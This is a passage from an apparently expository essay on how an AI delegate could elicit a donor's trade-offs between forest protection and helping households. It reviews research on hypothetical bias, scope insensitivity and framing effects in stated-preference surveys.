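People like those in the second group may be common in politics. *Lexicographic preferences in candidate choice* presents evidence that American voters look first at a candidate's party, and that gender matters more when the parties are the same. To find out whether Ana is like this, her delegate has to offer her far more households for the same forest and see whether she ever switches.

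Market researchers also report importance scores, which are even less suitable. A feature's score is the gap between its best and worst part-worths, divided by the sum of the gaps for all features. In Ana's ratings, forest has a gap of 3 points and households a gap of 2, so forest gets 60%. If the packages had offered only 500 or 1,000 hectares, the gap for forest would have been about 1 point and its importance about 33%, even though her preferences were the same.

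The ratio of Ana's part-worths would have stayed at 400 households per 1,000 hectares, as long as her ratings rise in a straight line. A delegate should be given that ratio, or the ratio of the coefficients in a choice model, estimated from Ana's own answers where possible. Caughey, Katsumata and Yamamoto (2021) acknowledge in *Item Response Theory for Conjoint Survey Experiments* that the standard AMCE analysis handles differences between people poorly. Yamamoto was one of the three researchers who proposed that analysis.

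If the fund decides by vote, AMCEs from a survey of the other donors could still help the delegate by estimating how much support a proposal might gain from another 1,500 hectares of forest. The delegate could use those estimates to choose which proposals to make, and Ana's own rate to decide which ones she would be glad to see pass.

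## Checking stated values against real payments

All of Ana's rates so far come from answers that cost her nothing. She may say that she would pay $40 to protect another 100 hectares and then refuse when someone asks for the money. How far her delegate can rely on these rates depends on how much this hypothetical bias inflates the dollar amounts and whether it also distorts the rate between forest and households.

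### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually ask one group an ordinary survey question and another group the same question with real payment. In a choice experiment, the paying group knows that the experimenter will draw one card at random and carry out the choice they made on it. The usual measure of bias is the average amount stated divided by the average amount paid. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of rainforest protection in which women stated $27.97 on average and paid $3.23, a ratio of about 9, while men stated $72.22 and paid $6.14, a ratio of about 12.

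Few studies can compare a survey with ordinary behaviour, as the study of the Swiss citizenship votes did. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) counted the benchmarks used to check choice experiments. Thirty-nine studies used an experiment with real consequences, and 16 used records such as GPS tracks or people's own reports of past choices. Only seven used the behaviour of people who had not been asked to take part in a study.

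### How large the bias is

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 ratios of stated to actual willingness to pay from 28 studies that used the same method to elicit both. The median ratio was 1.35, but a few very high ratios raised the mean to 2.60. The ten highest averaged 10.3, with a maximum of 25, while the other 73 averaged 1.54. Dividing Ana's $40 by the median gives about $30, and dividing it by the mean gives about $15. Murphy and colleagues could not find what the studies with very high ratios had in common, so a delegate can't tell which correction suits Ana.

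They also found that the ratio rises with the amount stated. Their simplest equation predicts a ratio of 1.84 when people state about $7 and 2.59 when they state about $27. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because a study that happens to get inflated answers will have both a high stated amount and a high ratio.

*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) reviewed 29 experiments and found more hypothetical bias for public goods than for private ones, and more for willingness to accept (WTA) than for willingness to pay (WTP). Murphy and colleagues later showed that the WTA result depended on two extreme values from a single study, which had used an auction for the real payments and an open-ended question for the hypothetical ones. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021)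 examined 86 records from 21 studies, most of which showed no bias or less than is typical for WTP. In Penn and Hu's own field experiment, people asked for about the same amount for a container of honey whether or not the sale was real.

If that is right, correcting for the bias will widen the gap between Ana's two prices. Suppose she states $40 as a buyer and $120 as a seller. Cutting only the buying price to $30 turns a threefold gap into a fourfold one.

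The bias also depends on what people are valuing. Kanya and colleagues collected 159 comparisons. Among those that reported average amounts, the average ratio was 5.99 for environmental goods, 1.75 for health and 2.27 for everything else. When they pooled the 54 comparisons with enough data to weight by precision, the ratio was 1.79 (interval 1.56 to 2.04). The health average comes from only nine ratios. About 90% of the health comparisons used one type of question in the survey and another for the real sale, so their ratios reflect the change in question as well as the effect of real payment.

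In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) found a much smaller bias for things that people buy in shops. In 115 comparisons from 77 studies, people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. Indirect methods such as conjoint analysis did worse than direct questions, although marketing textbooks recommend them because they resemble shopping. For an ordinary convenience good, the predicted overstatement was 9% with a direct question and 19% with an indirect one. For specialty goods, which take more effort to choose, it was 28% and 40%.

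Other reviews seem to contradict this. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice-based methods, and *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), a review of 131 studies, found less with choice experiments. But Murphy and colleagues counted yes/no votes as choices, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted yes/no questions about price as direct. The reviews also cover different goods, since Schmidt and Bijmolt left out public goods. The reviews don't settle which method is better for valuing a forest.

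Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 tests, all of choice experiments, and nearly twice as many found clear bias as found little or none. Seven of the ten health tests found little or none, perhaps because people take questions about their health seriously. Almost all the transport tests found bias, but mostly because the surveys gave values that were too low rather than too high. In one laboratory experiment, people valued avoiding a wait only 70% as highly in the survey as they did when the wait and the money were real. People who are comfortable when they answer a survey may underestimate how much they will dislike waiting.

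### Remedies and their record

A remedy is hard to judge without knowing what people really pay. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues report that about half of the tests compare two surveys in which nobody actually pays, one with the remedy and one without. If stated values fall, researchers usually count that as a success, even though the remedy may have lowered answers that were already accurate. If nothing changes, either the remedy failed or there was no bias to remove.

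Better evidence comes from nine studies, reviewed by Murphy and colleagues, that compared stated with real payments both with and without a correction. With correction, the median ratio of stated to real payments fell from 2.66 to 1.18, and the mean fell from 5.42 to 1.59. The studies used several kinds of correction, and the results for each kind are more mixed.

**Warnings.** With a "cheap talk" script, researchers tell people before the survey that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, suggest why, and ask them to answer as if the payment were real. In one study of food choices, a script reduced the bias without removing it. In another, on apples, the reductions were not statistically significant for most attributes. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) found that scripts work better when the bias is larger, for public goods,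 and together with a reminder of people's budgets or of other things they could buy, which makes a script more promising for a forest than for apples. But a warning doesn't show how much Ana herself overstates, and she may overcorrect.

**Discounting uncertain answers.** Researchers ask people how sure they are of a yes, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and count the less certain ones as no. This should help if unsure people say yes in a survey but don't pay when the money is real. In a study of donations by Champ and colleagues, stated gifts were well above real ones, but the difference disappeared among people who were very certain. The right cut-off is hard to choose. Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes and only 40 would pay. A cut-off that removes 20 of the yes answers is right, but researchers can't know this without the real payments. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited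 Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, conclude that the method can remove the bias completely or even overcorrect it.

According to the incentive argument for a single vote, people answer honestly if they think the survey may affect both what happens and what they pay. In one study, people who were told their answers would count gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who really paid, while a warning removed the bias for only one of the study's goods. Scripts that stress the consequences make people more likely to believe in them, but the effect on stated values varies. In a study of renewable energy, people were willing to pay more if they believed more strongly that the survey would influence policy, and less if they believed more strongly that they would have to pay. Convincing people only that the survey will influence policy could therefore make the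 bias worse.

Ana has good reason to think her answers matter, because her delegate will act on them. But a question about what she would pay is still hypothetical if the deals use the fund's money rather than hers. Asking her to trade hectares for households avoids this problem.

Some surveys ask people to swear to answer honestly, based on the finding that people tend to act in line with commitments they have made. In a hypothetical auction, people under oath bid more sincerely than people who had money at stake. In choice experiments, an oath lowered stated values in only one of the four tests. The other three had no real payments for comparison, so we can't tell whether the oath failed or people were already answering accurately. An oath also can't help people who honestly misjudge what they would do.

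**Adding real choices.** Where people have made similar choices in real life, analysts can fit one model to both the survey answers and the real choices. The survey answers are used to estimate the trade-offs, and the real choices are used to correct the estimates of how often people buy at all and how consistently they choose. Researchers can also base the questions on something a person has already done. In a study of commuters, ordinary survey questions underestimated the value of travel time, while questions based on each person's actual journey gave values statistically indistinguishable from those implied by real choices.

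Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, treat survey answers as evidence about what kind of people the respondents are, even if the answers are poor forecasts of what they will do. Suppose that half of workers say they would stop working if they fell ill, and half say they would carry on. Among those who do fall ill, 60% of the first group and 20% of the second stop working. If three quarters of the people who fall ill are from the first group, 50% of the ill stop working. That figure overstates what would happen if every worker fell ill, because the first group makes up only half of all workers. Weighting the two groups equally gives 40%, which corrects for who falls ill without assuming that workers predicted their own behaviour accurately.

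Méango and colleagues applied the method to older Americans who had said in 2016 how likely they were to be working two years later in good or poor health. The respondents' answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual behaviour in 2018 showed a smaller effect, and the combined estimate was close to that smaller effect. The method assumes that the traits behind people's answers include all those that affect both their health and their decision to work. It also requires data on real decisions, which nobody has for most of what Ana values.

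### Does the bias cancel out in a ratio?

Let v_F and v_H be what Ana would really pay for one more hectare and for helping one more household, and let s_F and s_H be what she says she would pay. If she multiplies both by the same factor k, then

s_F ÷ s_H = (k × v_F) ÷ (k × v_H) = v_F ÷ v_H.

If the factor is the same for both goods, it cancels, and her stated rate is correct however large k is. If the factors differ, the stated rate is off by a factor of k_F ÷ k_H. The table shows both cases for someone who states $40 for 100 hectares and $40 for helping 50 households.

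| | Stated | Real, if both factors are 2 | Real, if the factors are 3 for forest and 1.5 for households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hectares | $40 | $20 | $13.33 |
| 50 households | $40 | $20 | $26.67 |
| Households per hectare | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In a choice experiment, the utility of a programme can be written as g + aF + bH + cC, where g is the satisfaction of choosing any programme over "no change". Two common kinds of bias affect g or c but not the rate a ÷ b. People who want to look generous may exaggerate g, which makes them choose "no change" too rarely and raises the total they seem willing to pay. People who aren't really paying may also react too weakly to the cost C, which inflates the dollar values.

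Many of the results that Haghani and colleagues reviewed fit this pattern. In an experiment with steaks, people overstated how likely they were to buy one, but not how much more they would pay for a better one. An experiment on the colour of salmon had a similar result. Doctors' stated and actual prescriptions implied the same relative weights for the features of a medicine. Two studies of how pedestrians choose an escape route, which involved no money, found no significant bias. This evidence is encouraging, although a small study can easily miss a difference between two ratios.

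It also explains why the poor record of conjoint analysis in Schmidt and Bijmolt's review matters little for Ana's delegate. Schmidt and Bijmolt tested the total price people would pay for a product, which analysts usually work out by comparing the product with buying nothing. An exaggerated g would inflate that total without affecting the trade-offs between features.

Other evidence suggests that the factor differs from one good to another. One pair of experiments found significant bias in what people would pay for features of a wildlife campaign but not for features of a voucher, perhaps because supporting wildlife makes people feel good about themselves. In a study of food additives, information about taste affected people more when they had to buy and eat the food, while information about health risks affected them more in the hypothetical survey. The survey therefore probably distorted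 the trade-off between taste and health, and Ana's delegate needs this kind of rate, between two things other than money. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) also links the bias to how familiar the task is, and the same person can be more familiar with the task for one good than for another.

If the bias grows with the amount, as Murphy and colleagues found, it will exaggerate large differences. Their equation predicts that people who state $40 would pay about $14 and people who state $10 would pay about $5, so a stated ratio of 4 to 1 becomes a real ratio of about 3 to 1.

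Some AI researchers already rely on unpaid answers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports an experiment in which people compared two responses from a language model and stated what they would pay to get the better one. The paper justifies the lack of real payment by citing Murphy and colleagues as showing that paid and unpaid answers are not very different. The median ratio of 1.35 supports that claim, but some studies found very high ratios. A better defence would be that the experiment needs only the relative sizes of the amounts, but then the researchers would have to show that people overstate what they would pay by the same proportion for large and small improvements.

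Ana's two causes are both moral public goods, so her factors for them are probably closer to each other than her factors for a forest and a phone would be. Her factor doesn't have to match anyone else's, as long as it is the same for both causes. Comparisons between groups can't show whether one person's factor is the same for both.

### When there is no real payment to compare with

For non-use values, the benchmark is usually doubtful, because experimenters mostly ask for donations, often out of money they have just given the participants. If Ana truthfully says the forest is worth $40 to her but free-rides and gives only $10, a researcher will record a ratio of 4. In the data Kanya and colleagues collected, the average ratio was 4.53 for donations and 2.83 for ordinary fees. Part of that difference may come from free riding, and part from people donating to different kinds of goods from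 those they buy.

Feeling good about giving can instead raise real donations above what the good itself is worth to the donor, so researchers can't be sure whether the benchmark is too high or too low. When the benefits are a century away, they also can't wait to see how the people affected vote or what they buy.

Ana's delegate can still test her rate on a small scale. It could ask her to make several choices between hectares and households, after the fund agrees to pick one at random and carry it out. She would then have a real reason to choose carefully, without spending her own money. The test would show whether her stated rate holds for small trades near the present plan, but it could not confirm her dollar values or her rate for much larger trades.

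## Checking that values respond to quantity

If Ana would pay $40 to protect 100 hectares of forest, she should presumably pay more to protect 10,000. A survey can check this with a second question and no real payment, so the check works even for things nobody can buy. Some well-known surveys have failed it. Economists call it scope insensitivity when stated values rise too little, or not at all, as the amount of the good increases. Any value per hectare calculated from such answers depends on how many hectares the survey asked about.

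### 2,000 birds or 200,000

After the Exxon Valdez spill, Exxon paid a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test whether contingent valuation could measure non-use values. The team's best-known experiment appears in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Shoppers in two Atlanta malls wrote down the most they would pay to stop migratory birds dying in ponds of waste oil. Three groups read questionnaires that differed only in the number of birds. The last column shows the mean answer divided by the number of birds.

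| Birds saved | People asked | Mean | Median | Mean per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

Asking about a hundred times as many birds raised the mean answer by a tenth and left the median unchanged, and none of the differences was statistically significant. An analyst who used the price per bird to value saving 50,000 birds would get $2,000, $195 or $22 a person, depending on which group's answers she used. Desvousges later wrote that the result surprised him, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

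The questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the population, as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Carson argues that an ecologist who read those shares might also have given similar answers for all three. When Hanemann repeated the study in a mall with shares of 1% and 10%, people would pay significantly more for the larger share. This makes the original result less absurd, but people who respond to the percentage and ignore the number still don't have a price per bird. Carson conceded in an earlier review, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

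### A part that costs as much as the whole

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, found a related problem in a short telephone survey. They asked one group about a broad package of environmental services, then how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and then how much of that to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third heard only about rescue equipment. These are the mean answers:

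| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

Respondents valued rescue equipment at $123 on its own but only $14 as part of the broad package, an effect Kahneman and Knetsch called embedding. Carson replies that economic theory predicts this, since someone who has already paid for other services has less money left and may have less need of this one. But paying $136 for the whole package would take only a small share of most household budgets, so nearly all of the ninefold drop would have to come from the other services acting as substitutes. Even if Carson is right, rescue equipment has no single price until someone decides which services come before it in the list.

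The evidence on scope comes from the three groups' first answers ($136, $152 and $123), which are close together even though each good after the first was supposed to be part of the one before it. Carson objects that the first group had little reason to think that "environmental services" included preparing for disasters. That explains how the second group's figure could be higher than the first's, but not why the gap between disaster preparedness as a whole and its rescue component is fairly small.

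Critics often cite another claim by Kahneman, that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to save the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than to save those in one small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's published graph and found a difference of about 50%, which nobody had tested for statistical significance.

### How to test for scope

The bird study used a between-person test, the kind the NOAA panel recommended. This test is demanding because each group sees only one amount. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, points out in the book's second edition that shoppers can usually compare a small package with a large one before deciding what each is worth.

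In a within-person test, each person values several amounts of the same good, and people almost always offer more money for larger amounts. Critics reply that people may only be trying to look consistent. Carson's counterexample is a survey about Mono Lake in California, in which people valued three successive rises in the water level. They would pay a good deal for the first two but much less for the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's rock towers. They can't have been following a simple rule that more water is worth more money.

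Both tests usually ask only whether the difference is statistically significant, and the answer depends on the sample size as well as on people's values. In a large enough sample even a trivial difference will be significant. The adding-up test, which the economist Peter Diamond proposed, also checks the size of the response:

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, for someone who already has A).

Suppose Ana would pay $40 for 100 hectares and, having paid for those, $25 for 100 more. She should then be willing to pay about $65 for 200 hectares. The test allows for the second hundred being worth less than the first, so diminishing value doesn't explain a failure. But people valuing the second hundred have to imagine that they have already received and paid for the first, which is hard to do. Carson also cites an experiment in which students failed the test with coffee and pizza. That suggests the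 problem isn't limited to surveys, but the survey answers are no easier for a delegate to use.

A simpler measure is the scope elasticity, the percentage change in WTP divided by the percentage change in the amount of the good. Researchers usually calculate each percentage from the midpoint:

elasticity = [(WTP₂ − WTP₁) ÷ average WTP] ÷ [(Q₂ − Q₁) ÷ average Q].

When the number of birds rose from 2,000 to 200,000, the mean rose from $80 to $88. The $8 increase is 9.5% of the average of the two means, $84. The increase of 198,000 birds is 196% of the average of the two quantities, 101,000. The elasticity is therefore 0.095 ÷ 1.96, or about 0.05. An elasticity of 1 would mean that value rises in proportion to quantity, and 0 that it doesn't rise at all.

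### How often surveys pass

Diamond and Jerry Hausman wrote in 1994 that the studies by Kahneman and by Exxon's researchers were the only quantitative tests they knew of whether values respond to quantity. Carson then found more than 30 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different values for different amounts, including 19 on goods with substantial non-use value. In two large surveys with in-person interviews, one about chemical deposits off Los Angeles and the other about an Australian conservation zone, respondents valued the larger good almost twice as much as the smaller one. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method* reports that, in a later version of Carson's review, 31 studies found a response to scope and four did not.

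Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, were more pessimistic. By their count, only a little more than a third of studies passed, and the rest failed or had mixed results. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, objects that they classed some studies, including one of his, as mixed because the researchers had honestly reported how the result changed under different assumptions.

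One of Exxon's own studies shows why such counts are of limited use. People would pay $29 on average to protect a single wilderness area, and $79 to protect 57 areas that included it and had about ten times as much land. Carson counts this as a clear pass because the difference is far too large to be chance. Yet the value per acre fell by almost three quarters. A delegate that learned what people would pay for one area and scaled it up by acreage would badly overestimate what they would pay for all 57.

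### The Norwegian oil-spill survey

Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, looked for reasons why stated values respond weakly to quantity. Their 2013 survey asked 1,400 Norwegians to vote on a yearly tax to prevent an oil spill in the Arctic Lofoten islands. Each person heard about one of four spills, which ranged from 5 to 400 kilometres of fouled coast. From the smallest spill to the largest, the average values were 1,086, 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 Norwegian kroner (NOK). Only the smallest and largest spills had clearly different values, and the elasticity of value with respect to spill size between those two was 0.27. The value per kilometre fell from NOK 217 for the smallest spill to less than NOK 5 for the largest.

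Respondents were told that a spill was certain without the programme, but on average they put the chance of the smallest spill at 54% and of the largest at 27%. When Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for these beliefs, the values ranged from NOK 1,020 to 2,394 and the elasticity rose to 0.41. People had apparently offered less for the larger programme than they otherwise would have, partly because they thought it less likely to be needed.

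The result also depended on the analysis. Lopes and Kipperberg had dropped a quarter of the respondents because of the reasons they gave for their votes, and including them made values less responsive to spill size. With a method that assumes less about how values are spread across people, avoiding the smallest spill was worth NOK 1,141 and avoiding the largest was worth NOK 1,327. Avoiding either of the two middle spills was worth slightly less than avoiding the smallest, and the elasticity fell to 0.08.

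Even the formula matters. A percentage change from the midpoint can never exceed 200%, so it understates an 80-fold rise in fouled coast. If we compare logarithms instead, the main estimate of 0.27 becomes

log(1,869 ÷ 1,086) ÷ log(400 ÷ 5) = 0.12,

which means that each doubling of the spill adds only about 9% to its value.

### Choice experiments that assume the answer

In a discrete-choice experiment, people see different amounts side by side, which should make them more sensitive to quantity. But many analysts never find out how sensitive people are. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, show that the usual straight-line model forces the elasticity of willingness to pay with respect to quantity to equal 1, whatever people would actually pay.

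Dugstad and colleagues first examined ten environmental studies. Four modelled the relation between value and quantity only as a straight line, and just three discussed scope. Studies with more flexible models mostly found elasticities below 1. In their own experiment, on renewable energy in Norway, the estimates ranged from 0.13 to 0.58, depending on the attribute, the model, the region and the units used to describe wind power on the choice cards. So a precise rate from a choice experiment may be constant only because the analyst assumed a straight line. A delegate should check whether anyone tested for a curve before it applies such a rate to a large deal.

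### Why the response is weak

The most benign explanation is diminishing value, where each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A study of giant pandas found that people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares of habitat and almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200. If this is the cause, people should respond strongly to small amounts and less and less to larger ones, and their answers should pass the adding-up test. It would be a strange explanation for the bird study, though, because the first 2,000 birds would have to be worth $80 and the next 198,000 only $8. Someone who cares about individual birds could hardly value them that way, but someone who cares only whether the species survives might, since none of the three numbers was large enough to affect its survival.

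People may also have a small mental budget for the environment and spend it all on the first good they hear about. If so, answers should bunch near a ceiling, and people with more money to spare should respond more to quantity. In the Lofoten survey, allowing for income did not strengthen the response to quantity, and a median of $25 for birds doesn't look like the most that shoppers could afford.

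If people's values instead respond weakly to quantity because they doubt that large programmes will work, the response should recover once researchers adjust for those beliefs. In Lofoten it partly did. Doubt can even lead people to value a larger programme less than a smaller one. In a Kentucky survey, people valued saving all of the state's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all.

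Kahneman and Knetsch thought that people were buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause. If so, the price they would pay should depend on the cause and hardly at all on the quantity provided, and the effect should be stronger for donations than for taxes. Carson answers that economists needn't care why people would pay, as long as they really would. A delegate does need to care, because if Ana's $40 bought her the satisfaction of helping, it is almost no guide to how many households she would give up for a hectare. The Lofoten evidence is mixed. Adjusting for people who gave charitable reasons lowered the values by about NOK 400 and raised the elasticity to 0.38, but it did not make the differences between spills any more significant.

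Another possibility is that people picture a typical case, such as one bird soaked in oil, and put a price on how the picture makes them feel. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. If so, separate groups asked about different quantities should give similar answers, and people should respond more to quantity when they see two amounts together or when something makes the quantity vivid. Both predictions are correct. In research on health risks, for example, people responded little to the size of a risk when they only heard it described, but did respond when they also saw it drawn.

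*Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, by Baron and Greene (1996), compared several explanations in 11 experiments. The results mostly contradicted the explanations that people see the task as making a contribution, enjoy a warm glow from taking part, or run into a budget limit. They supported prominence, the idea that some features of a question get more attention than others. This is close to the mental-image explanation, since the kind of good is easier to notice and picture than the quantity.

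How carefully people have thought about their answers also seems to matter. The OECD describes a study in the United States and Canada in which separate groups valued cutting their risk of death over ten years by 1 in 1,000 or by 5 in 1,000. The larger cut should be worth about five times as much, because both are small. The ratio was statistically indistinguishable from five among people who felt confident about their answers, but leaving out people who had misunderstood the risks was not enough to produce that ratio.

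### "Hopeless", and the replies

Three long-standing problems led Hausman (2012) to reject the method in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*: scope, hypothetical bias, and the gap between WTP and WTA. He thought people make up their answers on the spot, and that until researchers solve these problems, the surveys should have "zero weight in public decision-making". He would rather leave such decisions to experts and the political process.

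Carson, writing in the same issue of the journal, replied that good surveys usually pass scope tests and that many of the supposed anomalies also occur in real markets. Timothy Haab, Whitehead and two other economists published a separate reply in 2013. Whitehead complained that Hausman had not really reviewed the research done since 1994. These replies show that Hausman's verdict was too sweeping. But even if a survey is better than counting the public's losses as zero, as Carson argues, it can still be too inaccurate to set the terms of a trade.

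Desvousges, Mathews and Train addressed the harder question of whether the response is large enough. Their 2012 review found only three studies that made it possible to judge this, and concluded that the response was inadequate in all three. One of these studies had passed the ordinary scope test, and they argued that neither diminishing value nor substitution could explain its result. In 2015 they adapted its questionnaire for their own adding-up test, which split one programme into four parts, and found that the responses failed the test.

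Whitehead objected that the data were too poor to support the conclusion, partly because support for the programme didn't fall steadily as its price rose. Desvousges, Mathews and Train listed 12 mistakes in his critique. He admitted to one of them, treating overlapping confidence intervals as proof that two values don't differ. In his corrected calculation, the four parts add up to $1,114, while the interval for the whole programme runs from $234 to $2,062. The data therefore don't show whether adding-up holds or fails, since the whole could be worth about a fifth of the parts' total or nearly twice as much.

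Both sides had money at stake. According to Whitehead, BP paid for the 2015 study after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and Whitehead himself had worked for the State of Florida on the same disaster. Carson led the Alaska survey and has often worked for government agencies. This helps to explain why the researchers read the same numbers so differently, though it isn't a reason to dismiss any of them.

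Researchers still disagree about how much response is enough. The NOAA panel first asked for "adequate" responsiveness, then said in 1994 that "plausible" would have been a better word and that deciding what qualifies takes judgement. Some researchers have suggested a minimum elasticity of 0.2 or 0.5. Lopes and Kipperberg accept 0.2, and their main estimate is above that threshold when calculated with the midpoint formula but below it when calculated with logarithms. Dugstad and colleagues reject any fixed threshold because standard theory allows any elasticity between 0 and 1, including values very close to 0. But if almost any response fits the theory, a response that fits is weak evidence that people were paying attention to the quantity.

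### Trades at scales no survey has asked about

Suppose Ana would pay $40 to protect 100 hectares, and another donor proposes a deal involving 10,000 hectares, which is 100 times the area. If the elasticity is the same at every size, the larger area is worth $40 × 100^e to her, where e is the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Value of 10,000 hectares | Value per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $63 | 0.6 cents |
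| 0.3 | $159 | 1.6 cents |
| 0.6 | $634 | 6.3 cents |
| 1 | $4,000 | 40 cents |

The delegate can't tell from a single answer which row applies, and the rows differ by a factor of more than 60. The elasticity may also not be constant. A larger amount can even be worth less than a smaller one, as was nearly the case with the third rise in Mono Lake, and some people would welcome a few more wolves but not many more.

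Hypothetical bias can cancel out when the delegate divides one dollar value by another, but scope insensitivity may not. Ana's rate of half a household per hectare came from a question about 100 hectares. If the survey had asked about 1,000 hectares and she had still said $40, the researcher's choice of quantity would have cut her rate to a twentieth of a household per hectare. This is another reason to ask her about hectares and households directly, using the quantities in the proposed deal.

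The delegate should also ask about at least one smaller and one larger deal, so that its estimates fall between her answers rather than beyond them. If her answers barely change, it can show them to her together and ask why. She may say that the fund could never manage 10,000 hectares, in which case the delegate should ask again about a programme she believes in. She may realise that she hadn't noticed the number. Or she may say that saving some forest is what matters to her and the rest adds little, in which case the delegate should be willing to give up the later hectares for little in return.

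## Rewording and repeating the question

To test for scope, researchers change the quantity and hope the answer changes. They can also keep the options the same and change only the wording, or ask the same person the same question on another day. Her answer should then stay the same, unless she learned something from the new wording or has changed her mind.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third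 chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

| Wording | Chose the sure programme | Chose the risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | 22% | 78% |

This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by describing the same options differently. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have picked the sure programme under one wording and the risky one under the other, because 72% and 78% add up to 50 points more than 100%.

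Tversky and Kahneman explain the result by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra life saved or lost counts for less the further the total is from that point. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people take the sure gain. Losing 400 feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, so people gamble to avoid the sure loss.

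The effect has held up in much larger samples, though it is smaller than in the original study. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.69, compared with 0.60 in an earlier replication with 6,344 people. According to *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which describes the same survey, 66% chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and 37% when they read about lives lost. The gap was about 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original.

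People also choose differently when someone divides a decision into parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which add up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite pair, although it is better, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When another 86 students saw the two combinations added up, all of them chose the better one. If Ana's delegate is negotiating several deals at once, it should show her their combined effect on the fund instead of asking her to approve each one separately.

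Ana can misjudge a deal that depends on other people's consent in a similar way. In another of these experiments, people had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage of a game, and had to say in advance what they would choose there. Of 85 people, 74% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. A different group was shown the overall odds of the same options, a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. One person in ten played for real money. If a forest deal is certain once the other donors agree, but they probably won't, Ana may value it as if it were certain.

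### When the new words carry information

A changed answer is an error only if both wordings gave the person the same information. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) describes an experiment in which he asked people how they had read such numbers. Of those who saw the usual wording, 64% read the number as "at least" that many and 30% as "exactly" that many. Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads the options this way can sensibly choose differently under the two wordings. Only people who read the numbers as "at least" showed the framing effect. When Mandel spelled out both parts ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), most people read the numbers as exact and the effect disappeared.

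The framing effect did not disappear in a larger study. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave 1,697 American adults four choices each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, participants chose the risky option 24% of the time when outcomes were described as gains and 48% when they were described as losses. With both options described in full, they chose it 25% and 35% of the time. The full descriptions thus cut the gap by more than half, to about 10 percentage points. Earlier studies of complete descriptions typically had fewer than 100 participants, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size. DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", which would still favour the sure option when the wording is about gains.

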